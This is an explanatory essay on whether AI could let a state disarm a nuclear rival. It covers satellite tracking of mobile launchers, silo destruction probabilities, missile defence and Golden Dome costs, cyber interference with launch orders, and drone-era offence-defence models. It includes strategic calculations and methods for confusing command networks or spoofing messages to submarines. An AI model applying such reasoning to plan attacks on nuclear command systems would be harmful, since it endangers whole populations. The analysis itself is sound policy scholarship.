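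*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assumed that crews would operate them badly. A well-run force can move in short bursts when satellites are out of view or the weather is poor. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that defenders could defeat tracking by radar satellites with measures that were cheap or already available. Larger satellite networks will shorten the gaps in coverage, so timing movements will protect launchers less, but tunnels and decoys will still work.

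Launchers also depend on people, who are in some ways easier to track than trucks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) noted that the fake phone masts police use to follow criminals could also locate commanders or the technicians who keep a missile force running. In 2020, the institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* described a "growing ability" to attack other states' nuclear forces even when they are mobile. Crews can leave their phones behind and keep radio silence, but a launcher that rarely communicates is harder for its own government to control.

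### Silos and a surprise attack in peacetime

Silos don't move, and satellites have photographed them for decades. Thick concrete used to protect them because most warheads landed too far away, and Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely removed that protection. A standard approximation gives the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo as

**1 − 0.5^((r ÷ c)²)**

where *r* is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo and *c* is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If *r* is 200 metres and *c* is also 200, the chance is 50 per cent. If *c* falls to 100 metres, it rises to 94 per cent, and at 50 metres it exceeds 99.99 per cent. After that, failures of the missile itself matter more than misses. If one missile in ten fails, sending two warheads on separate missiles gives a 99 per cent chance of destroying the silo. AI adds little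 to this, since better guidance had made missiles accurate long before the recent advances.

A country can build more silos than it has missiles and keep moving the missiles between them. The United States planned something similar for its MX missile during the Cold War. According to DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from a Pentagon information centre, the design included viewing ports in the shelter roofs so that the Soviet Union could check that the empty shelters held no missiles. The other option is to launch the missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, which leaves little time to think and could start a war over a false alarm.

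Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a peacetime attack would be much easier than the difficulty of finding hidden weapons suggests. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, most of their submarines in port and their bombers at known airfields, so only the handful of submarines at sea are hard to find. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach their targets in under ten minutes, while leaders might need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

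This is a serious weakness in the defenders' normal habits. But the attacker would have to prepare the largest nuclear strike in history without anyone noticing. Pimpale acknowledges that massing submarines or readying bombers might reveal the plan, in which case the victim would disperse its forces. Even with surprise, the attacker would still need to find the last few submarines. A worried government could also guard against surprise by always keeping more submarines at sea and some launchers outside their garrisons.

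### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose the rival is on alert, with 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers in the field, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. Leaving aside silos and bombers, and assuming each failure is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99 to the power of 110, or about 33 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
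|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

In the earlier worked example, conquest became worthwhile only when the chance of nuclear retaliation fell below 0.07 per cent. To make the chance of any weapon surviving that low, the attacker could fail no more than about once in every 160,000 attempts to destroy a weapon. A surviving weapon might fail to launch, which would relax the requirement somewhat, but it would still be extraordinary for any military operation.

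In practice, failures would be correlated. If the attacker uses the same software to look for every launcher, one kind of camouflage could hide them all. At one extreme, the attacker might have a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying all 110 weapons and a 1 per cent chance of finding none. Each weapon would still have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors would still be 1.1. The chance of complete success would be 99 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if failures were independent, but an attacker that failed would face all 110 weapons.

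Correlated errors make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make the failures much worse. They also make a second search less useful. Two independent searches that each miss 10 per cent of launchers will together miss only 1 per cent, but if the same camouflage netting defeats both, they will still miss 10 per cent. A shared weakness also limits the chance of complete success, however good the sensors and missiles are. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has a hiding method nobody has noticed, the chance of destroying every weapon can't exceed 95 per cent.

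### Could an attacker know that it would work?

A leader would also have to believe the estimate of whether a disarming strike would work, and Fearon argues that there is no good way to produce one. The strike would consist of many thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people, and nobody could rehearse them all together against the real target. Simulations would rest on assumptions about how the enemy hides its weapons, and the enemy has a strong incentive to mislead anyone watching.

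He also describes limits that would apply even to an AI far more capable than any human. It could not break the laws of physics or reliably forecast events that depend on a vast number of small, unobserved interactions. It also could not predict a coin toss without detailed information about the toss, so a commander who chooses a hiding place at random can keep the choice secret until the order goes out. Random movements stop an attacker from predicting where a launcher will go, but they don't hide it from a satellite that is watching it.

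Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, makes a bolder claim. Finding every weapon means combining data from many kinds of sensor, and Geist argues that this may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work would grow so quickly with the number of objects that no possible computer could finish it. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. One reason for caution is that proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while an attacker would need only a good enough answer to one case.

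Missing information is harder to overcome than slow computation. Stefanick cites work showing that if false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power, because the data do not show where they are. Better sensors can help, but the defender can respond with more decoys and jamming.

Parts of the task can be tested, however. American submarines that followed Soviet ones could confirm each day that they still knew where their targets were. An AI system could predict the location of every launcher each morning and compare its predictions with later photographs. Thousands of correct predictions would be real evidence, and would probably impress a president more than a simulation. But they would only cover peacetime behaviour, and in a crisis the enemy might disperse its forces and use tricks it had never shown before.

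Leaders might also trust such a system too much. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes "hype periods" when a technology is new and people think it works better than it does and are less likely to look for errors. Deterrence partly depends on the attacker's doubts, so unjustified confidence could be as dangerous as a real ability to disarm the enemy.

### If AI advances faster than defenders can adapt

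Defenders need time to build decoys, dig tunnels and make submarines quieter, and they must first realise that they need to. Winter-Levy accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could therefore open a window of vulnerability, in which the attacker's abilities improve faster than the defender can respond. This could happen without warning if the advance lay in analysing data the attacker already collected. Other governments would see a fleet of underwater drones or a new satellite network, but they might not notice better software.

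This kind of hidden advance would threaten mobile launchers much more than submarines, because satellites already photograph the roads launchers use, while the ocean is largely unmonitored. A state that relied on a few launchers could suddenly be in danger. To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would also have to find their submarines, which would probably require new equipment that is slow to build and hard to hide.

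Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could achieve a breakout in two to five years, and expects it to answer each new countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. That is plausible for software, but factories and launch sites would slow the attacker down. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker's armed forces would also need time to test the system and change their plans. Some of the best defences, however, are ready now. A government that feared an attack could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of garrison long before it matched its rival's AI.

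Even the suspicion that a rival could destroy a state's nuclear weapons could be dangerous. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI could reliably locate submarines, a state might become less confident that it could retaliate. It might then let junior commanders launch without orders from the capital, or plan to fire at the first sign of an attack. Both measures protect the deterrent but make an accidental war more likely. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a planned, unprovoked first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

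### Is destroying 95 per cent worth anything?

An attacker that could not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons might still destroy most of them. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think this would make little difference, because they believe in assured destruction, the idea that a state is deterred as long as its enemy can certainly inflict unacceptable damage on it. On this view, even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, and efforts to threaten the rest only encourage an arms race.

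The rival view, damage limitation, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a government should try to reduce its losses even if it can't avoid them. American policy has long followed this view. Its supporters add that an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit the damage to itself. In Winter-Levy's view, how much damage a country would accept is a political question that better technology can't settle.

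The danger of retaliation depends heavily on the size of the rival's arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would leave 75 from an arsenal of 1,500, but two from an arsenal of 40. It would also reduce the damage from retaliation by less than 95 per cent, because the rival would probably aim its remaining warheads at the attacker's largest cities first.

Assuming that damage falls in proportion to the number of weapons destroyed is generous to the attacker. On that assumption, destroying 95 per cent of the weapons in the worked example would cut the damage from retaliation from 10,000 to 500, while the prize of conquest is worth 100. If the victim then fired its remaining weapons, the attacker would lose five times the value of the prize.

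The ability to carry out such a strike could still change a crisis. In the earlier example of Fearon's auction of risk, cutting the attacker's possible loss to 500 would raise the highest risk of nuclear war the attacker would accept from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, the same as the defender's. The defender could no longer count on the attacker to back down first, and the two might push the risk of nuclear war far higher before either backed down.

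## Could missile defence or cyberattack block the retaliation?

A first strike that missed some weapons could still succeed if those weapons never reached their targets. The attacker could shoot down the missiles in flight or interfere with the order to fire them. Pimpale treats missile defence as essential to a disarming strike, since even a well-executed attack would probably miss some weapons.

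### From launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, describes how the United States would try to stop it:

1. Satellites and nearby radars detect the launch within about a minute.
2. The engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile then releases its warhead, and the warhead, any decoys and the discarded rocket parts coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes.
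3. Ground radars track this cloud of objects, and commanders launch interceptors from Alaska or California towards the place where they expect it to be.
4. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" 1.4 metres long, which destroys its target by ramming it.
5. A more precise radar, if one is in the right place, helps to pick out the warhead. The kill vehicle's own infrared sensor sees the objects only as points of light until a few seconds before impact.
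6. The kill vehicle steers into the object its computer has selected, and radars and satellites try to confirm what it hit.

The United States has 44 of these interceptors, which cost about $70 million each. They have hit the target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The tests were also easier than a real attack. For every successful test, the testers had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background, and the system has never faced several missiles at once.

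### Why decoys help the side firing the missiles

A metal-coated balloon can pass for a warhead in space, where both follow the same path. In the atmosphere, air resistance would quickly separate the light balloon from the heavy warhead. The country firing the missile can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so the real target looks like a decoy. It could also explode one warhead high above the Earth, creating a cloud of electrically charged gas hundreds of kilometres wide that would block tracking radars.

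Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike. The attacker fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. A warhead gets through only if both miss, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). So about four warheads would get past the 200 interceptors, and the American Physical Society estimates that one could kill a million people in a large city.

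If each warhead comes with ten convincing decoys, the attacker faces 1,100 objects and needs 2,200 interceptors to get the same result. With only 200 interceptors, the best it can do is fire one at each of 200 objects, and about 85 warheads will get through.

Four hits would still be far too many for the attacker in the earlier example, which needed a chance of retaliation below 0.07 per cent. To make the chance of even one hit that low, it would have to fire eight interceptors at each object, or 8,800 in all. Even that would not help if every kill vehicle had the same design flaw or the same type of balloon defeated them all.

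### Golden Dome

An interceptor that hits a missile while the missile's engines are still burning avoids the problem of decoys, because none have been released yet. The engines burn so briefly that the interceptor must already be close by. One way to achieve this is to keep interceptors in orbit, which is the most contentious part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025.

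Satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are in the wrong place. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many a defender would need, using a method from 1990. Their results correspond to

**m × sin L × (2R ÷ (v(b − t) + a))²**

where *m* is the number of missiles fired together, *a* is the radius of the area they come from, *L* is the northernmost latitude to cover and *R* is the Earth's radius. The interceptor flies at speed *v*, the missile burns for time *b*, and the defence takes time *t* to detect the launch and respond. The time available, *b* − *t*, matters most because the formula squares the distance an interceptor can cover in it.

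The table applies this to 110 missiles in China's densest silo field, with interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second. The first two rows are from Lair and colleagues, and the other two apply the same formula to faster-burning missiles.

| Missile burn time | Time to respond | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 27,000 |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 23,000 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 130,000 |
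| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 91,000 |

AI could plausibly help a defender respond in 15 seconds, but that would leave no time for a human decision and might mean shooting at a peaceful space launch. The saving is also small compared with what China could gain from faster-burning missiles. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only about 5 per cent heavier. All these figures are also based on one interceptor per missile, with no second shot.

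The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the missile defence system Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About $720 billion of that would be for space-based interceptors, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). This would pay for keeping 7,800 satellites in orbit, each lasting five years, which could engage only ten missiles launched almost together. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that such a system would probably still fail against an all-out attack.

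The Pentagon itself puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, and its plan now looks much more modest than Trump's order. In September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said the priority was to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage would link existing weapons and sensors by 2028, and the second would add newer technology, such as lasers, by 2035. Defending leaders against a surprise attack would help the United States to retaliate, which would strengthen American deterrence without making it much easier to disarm Russia or China.

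Most of Golden Dome's progress so far has been in software and ground tests. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale trials tested software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should start in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the programme had committed all of the nearly $25 billion that Congress gave it in 2025. Its next budget is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion outside the normal budget process, while Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion within it.

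### Could AI make interceptors cheap enough?

Govind Pimpale responded to these figures in AI Frontiers in June 2026, arguing that AI could change the prices. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against missile defence, and a rival can always defeat the defence by building more missiles.

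A country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the design, testing analysis and paperwork behind its weapons. Its interceptors might then cost $100,000 each, while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million for a missile. The country could cancel each dollar of the rival's missile spending with ten cents of its own, so building more missiles would no longer help the rival. Pimpale expects savings on this kind of hardware by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The savings could pay for thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

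The evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including finance and legal, another 21 to 22 per cent. Both categories are largely office work that AI might do. Parts could get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Weapons should offer larger savings than commercial rockets because they require more paperwork and more staff with security clearances.

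These accounts support a smaller saving than the one in the example. Production makes up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent of spending, so a $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million even if AI made all the research and administration free. To reach $100,000, production costs would also have to fall by 97 or 98 per cent. The star tracker shows that one component's cost can fall that far, but welding, fuel and assembly are different, so their costs may not. Pimpale's own forecast is a reduction "by an order of magnitude", or tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

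Decoys could make missile defence expensive even if each interceptor cost only $100,000. Firing two interceptors at each object would cost $200,000, so stopping a $1 million missile that releases one warhead and four decoys would cost $1 million. With ten decoys, it would cost $2.2 million. The rival might also use AI a year or two behind the leader's to make its missiles cheaper, and a tenfold saving would cancel most of the leader's advantage.

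Interceptors in orbit avoid the decoys, but launching them is expensive. In the Chinese example with a 190-second burn, each additional missile in the silo field requires about 248 more interceptors. Lair and colleagues estimate that each satellite weighs about 715 kilograms and that launches cost SpaceX itself roughly $857 a kilogram. Even if AI made the satellites free, launching 248 of them would cost about $150 million, to offset one missile that costs $1 million in Pimpale's example. Launch costs would have to fall more than a hundredfold to close that gap.

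Pimpale's scheme looks more feasible when a first strike has already destroyed the silos. If one surviving submarine fired 16 missiles with a 190-second burn from the Arctic, stopping them would take about 6,000 interceptors by the same formula, or 12,000 to allow two shots at each missile. Several submarines in different oceans would not raise the number, because each would have different interceptors overhead. SpaceX already operates about 10,500 Starlink satellites, so a constellation of this size is conceivable. If the missiles had a 100-second burn, two shots at each would take about 62,000 interceptors, but a country might need years to replace the missiles on its submarines.

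Production would limit how quickly an attacker could exploit such an opening. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so a constellation of 100,000 would need 20,000 replacements a year. Pimpale also accepts that experiments will eventually limit the speed of research, however capable AI becomes. If flight tests and other experiments take up a quarter of a project's schedule, even instant design work would make the project at most four times faster. Skipping the tests would be reckless because existing interceptors have missed almost half the time.

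Other governments could watch the interceptor satellites go up and prepare to destroy them. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory, cited by Lair and colleagues, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors in orbit at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the ones in that study. But neither country would need to destroy the whole constellation if it could keep a gap open for long enough to fire its missiles through.

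### Shorter flights and other routes

Missile defence also depends on the retaliation coming from an expected direction and leaving enough time to respond. The fast submarine-launched missiles that could help an attacker achieve surprise could also be used to retaliate. A surviving submarine near the attacker's coast would leave the defence only about ten minutes to respond. Russia's new Sarmat missile may be able to approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding many of the radars that face north.

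Nuclear weapons can be delivered by cruise missile or torpedo as well as by ballistic missile. Cruise missiles fly low through the atmosphere, where interceptors in space are little use. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and destroy a coastal city. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take about two days to travel 5,000 kilometres, but retaliation does not have to be quick to deter an attack. An attacker would need a separate defence against Poseidon, and would face the same difficulties of hearing things underwater that protect submarines.

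A government could also hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container or smuggle one into an enemy city in advance, and no missile shield would stop it. But this is a poor basis for deterrence. It requires trusting a few agents with the bomb abroad, and their discovery in peacetime could start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. The government also couldn't advertise the threat without prompting a search. The possibility of a smuggled bomb makes more sense as a reason for an attacker to doubt that it has found every weapon.

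Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest an even more extreme alternative, in which a weak state threatens to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile in a remote place. The bombs would never have to leave the country. But a nuclear winter would depend mainly on soot from burning cities, so explosions far from cities might do little to the climate. It is also hard to believe that a government would carry out such a threat if it still had any hope of saving its own population.

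### Attacking the chain of command

An attacker might stop the launch order instead of the missiles. A nuclear command network usually has four parts: satellites and radars that warn of an attack, command posts that assess the warning, leaders who can authorise a launch, and communications that carry the order to the crews. In the United States, only the president can give the order. Staff turn it into a coded message and send it by several routes, including cables, satellites, ground radio and aircraft that can transmit to submerged submarines. The crews then check that the message is genuine.

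Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack the warning systems outright, but might use software flaws found by AI to confuse officials or slow them down. False data could make real missiles look like a technical fault. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and leaders need 15 to decide, an extra 15 minutes of confusion would let the incoming missiles destroy silos before the missiles inside could launch.

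The same delay would make almost no difference to a submarine at sea, which could retaliate the next day or the next week. A cyberattack therefore helps mainly if the attacker can destroy the remaining weapons during the delay. If those weapons are on submarines in defended waters, the earlier example suggests the attacker would need to keep the network down for months.

Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. They think the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Military networks often rely on an air gap, meaning they have no connection to the internet, but this protection is imperfect. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably crossed an air gap on a USB stick. Software updates, suppliers and disloyal staff offer other ways in. But an attacker usually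 has to plant the malicious code long beforehand, and then can't easily check whether it still works. Routine equipment replacement might remove it without the attacker knowing.

AI has become very good at breaking into ordinary networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The models began with access to the network, and no one was trying to stop them. An attacker facing an isolated military system must first get inside, may know little about the system's equipment, and needs the attack to work against several separate communication routes at a particular minute. A failed attempt could also give the plan away. The results are still a warning for the parts of a command network that connect to other systems, such as contractors' computers. Defenders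 can use such models to look for flaws, although a country far behind in AI would have weaker ones.

Russia and Britain have also prepared for the loss of their leaders or communications. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s sometimes called the "dead hand". By most accounts, leaders switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors then monitor for nuclear explosions on Russian territory and a loss of contact with the high command. If both occur, a crew in a protected bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire as they fly over the country. Accounts differ on how much of this is automatic. Perimeter makes killing the leadership less useful, but an attacker might jam its sensors and radio links or feed them false data.

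Under Britain's simpler arrangement, each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, and the crew keeps it in a safe. A commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may or may not be to retaliate. The crew does not need a code from London to fire. If an attacker cut all communication with the submarine, the silence would therefore help lead the commander to open the letter. To prevent that, the attacker would have to send convincing imitations of routine government messages after destroying the government.

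An attacker that wants the victim to surrender has a further reason to leave the command network working. Someone has to order the surviving submarines not to fire, and their crews have to receive the order and believe it.

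## Do AI and drones favour the attacker or the defender on the battlefield?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a few dozen more rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Invading any other state is a contest between conventional armies. In the example in the first section, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of beating such a state came out slightly ahead. With the other numbers unchanged, the attacker no longer comes out ahead if that chance falls below about 63 per cent, or if the cost of the war rises from 20 to more than 27. New weapons could therefore tip the decision to invade either way without changing war very much.

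### Technology and how armies use it

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take ground compared with holding it, given the technology of the day. One way to measure it is by spending: if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who set out the theory in 1978, argued that states have more to fear from one another when attack is easy, because each has a reason to strike first. Machine guns and barbed wire in the First World War are the usual example of technology that favours defence, an effect European governments failed to foresee.

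Stephen Biddle, another American political scientist, argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) that the balance depends more on how armies use their forces than on technology. Troops who spread out, use cover and move in small groups while their own guns suppress the enemy can survive weapons that would slaughter a dense column. In March 1918 the German army attacked in roughly this way, with much the same weapons that had produced years of deadlock, and advanced about 60 kilometres. On this view, drones have no fixed effect on the balance, because they kill far more soldiers in an army that parks its tanks in rows than in one that hides them.

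Biddle's book *Military Power* allows for cases in which numbers or technology overwhelm skill, such as the 1991 Gulf War, as the Lawyers, Guns and Money blog post *Biddle* (2006) points out. AI also blurs the distinction between skill and technology. If software can plan where to disperse a brigade and when to move it, a badly trained army might buy some of the competence it lacks. But its troops would still have to follow the plan under fire. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) expects organisation and doctrine to shape how far AI disrupts the military balance.

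### When both sides get more weapons

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attacker and defender can change with how much the two sides spend, which a single ratio such as three to one does not capture. In the paper's model of an invasion, a border has several points where an attacker could break through, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can to that limit.

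Their illustration has ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit of force fits at each point, and the force that breaks through there equals the attacker's strength minus twice the defender's. The table applies this to two armies of equal size.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Total force that breaks through |
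|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can send a bigger force through thinly held stretches of the border. Later, the defender has enough troops to hold every point. Once each army reaches five units, the attacker could double or triple its army without getting anyone through, because the extra troops would not fit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

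France's Maginot Line fits the first half of the pattern. Cost was one reason the fortifications covered only part of the eastern border, and in 1940 Germany went around them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their forces on five beaches in Normandy. A German army large enough to hold every plausible site might have stopped them.

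The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a military network has ten hidden flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has not found and fixed. On average, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if both find all ten. Better AI tools could therefore favour attackers for some years and defenders after that, provided that programmers do not add new flaws faster than the tools find old ones.

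Missile defence does not seem to follow this pattern. In the earlier example, about four of 100 warheads got past 200 interceptors, and about 40 of 1,000 would get past 2,000. A ship under missile attack cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones might come closer to forming one, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms will end up favouring defence.

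AI and robotics let armies grow without recruiting more soldiers. A country with a long border and a small army is near the top of the table, where adding weapons on both sides initially helps the attacker. If it can buy enough drones to watch and cover the whole border, it moves towards the bottom. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a large attacker could send a second wave after the first had worn down the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold over several rounds but did not explore this in depth.

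### How much quality can make up for numbers

An army with better weapons may face one with more of them. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of such a fight during the First World War. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green units, and let *r* and *g* be the rates at which each unit destroys enemy units. Then the two sides lose units at the rates

**dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR**

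MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle, where *R* and *G* are the two sides' numbers and *r* and *g* are their effectiveness. In these models, the side that starts with the larger value of effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

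Suppose 100 advanced drones meet 300 simple ones. The simple drones have a strength of 1 × 300², or 90,000. To match that, each advanced drone must be nine times as effective, since 9 × 100² is also 90,000. At exactly nine times, the two sides destroy each other completely. At ten times, the advanced side wins with about 32 drones left.

In January 2026 the American research institute RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which applies Lanchester's law to aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises one of its scenarios, in which 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, lose to 950 cheap ones. By Lanchester's law, about 300 of the cheap aircraft would survive. RAND based the ninefold advantage on Germany's Me 262 jet against the American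 propeller-driven P-51 in 1945, and treats it as roughly the most that any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy. The report also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58. At that ratio, 950 robots would cost about as much as 200 crewed jets, so the larger force would also be cheaper.

The square law holds only if every unit can see and shoot at the enemy all the time, which rarely happens. When artillery fires blindly into an area, having more troops there also means more casualties, so strength grows in proportion to numbers, not their square. A side outnumbered three to one then needs three times the effectiveness. MacKay reports that the model fits the data from large battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes poorly. One analysis of many battles implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7.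 On that estimate, the outnumbered side would need only about 2.2 times the effectiveness. MacKay adds that the best-fitting values vary so much from battle to battle that such formulas can't predict the next one.

Missiles and attack drones also break Lanchester's assumption that fire is a steady stream of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that drones behave more like salvos of anti-ship missiles, for which the American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised a separate model. Suppose a ship can shoot down 12 drones that arrive together. Two separate waves of ten do no damage, but if all 20 arrive at once, eight get through. A weaker fleet that fires first can therefore sink a stronger one before it fires back. An attacker gains by concentrating its drones, but grouping the ships or vehicles that launch them only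 makes them easier to hit.

### Why AI might help the defender

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' book, James Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence once more than one state has it. AI should make it easier to find and hit targets. An army has to cross ground to take territory, which exposes its soldiers, while the defenders can stay under cover. Fearon sees no reason why better surveillance and aim would help the fire covering an advance more than the fire aimed at the advancing troops.

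Davis's figures show how dangerous the crossing has become. For the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 small drones steered by video. A drone operator can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to shoot back. If each attack has a one in ten chance of stopping the tank, one operator has a 47 per cent chance of stopping it in time, and two working together have a 72 per cent chance.

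An attacker's drones can do the same to the defender's tanks, so Davis does not think that cheap drones simply favour defence. Both sides need to gather troops at times, whether to seize a position or to hold it against an assault, and gathering exposes them to drones. Davis advises staying dispersed, suppressing the enemy's sensors and drones, and concentrating only for the assault itself. This is harder for the side that has to move, but a defender that cannot assemble reserves may be unable to close a gap once the attacker has made one.

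Hacking could also discourage attacks. Fearon points out that if each side can secretly penetrate the other's military systems, neither can be sure that its own will work when needed. An invasion needs many units to act together on schedule, so this uncertainty ought to make leaders more reluctant to start one. He calls this effect a "mild force for peace" and expects it only if both sides have roughly equal abilities.

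### What could help the attacker

Fearon accepts that a state's conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while, if it could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own. Lanchester's model shows why. If 300 defenders lose contact with one another and 100 attackers can fight them as three separate groups of 100, the defenders' combined strength falls from 300² to three times 100². To win, each attacker then needs to be just over three times as effective as a defender, rather than more than nine times. The calculation assumes that the isolated groups do not come to each other's aid, but a trained army can prepare for losing contact by giving local commanders standing orders and by keeping spare radios, cables and messengers.

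How long such an advantage would last is unclear. According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers think AI could eventually favour cyber defence by writing software with fewer flaws, although an enemy that took over an army's AI security system would gain access to everything it protects. But a surprise attack needs to work only once, and an invader that cut off a small country's military communications for two days might reach the capital before they were restored.

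AI could also help an attacker hide its preparations. Satellites and cheap sensors make it hard to assemble an invasion force unseen, but a RAND paper describes software that would manage deception continuously, timing troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, generating false radio traffic and sending out decoys. The attacker would only need to hide where the main attack would come, as the Allies did before Normandy, so that the defender kept its forces spread out. Defenders can use the same software to hide their guns and headquarters, but they have to fool the enemy every day because the attacker chooses when to attack.

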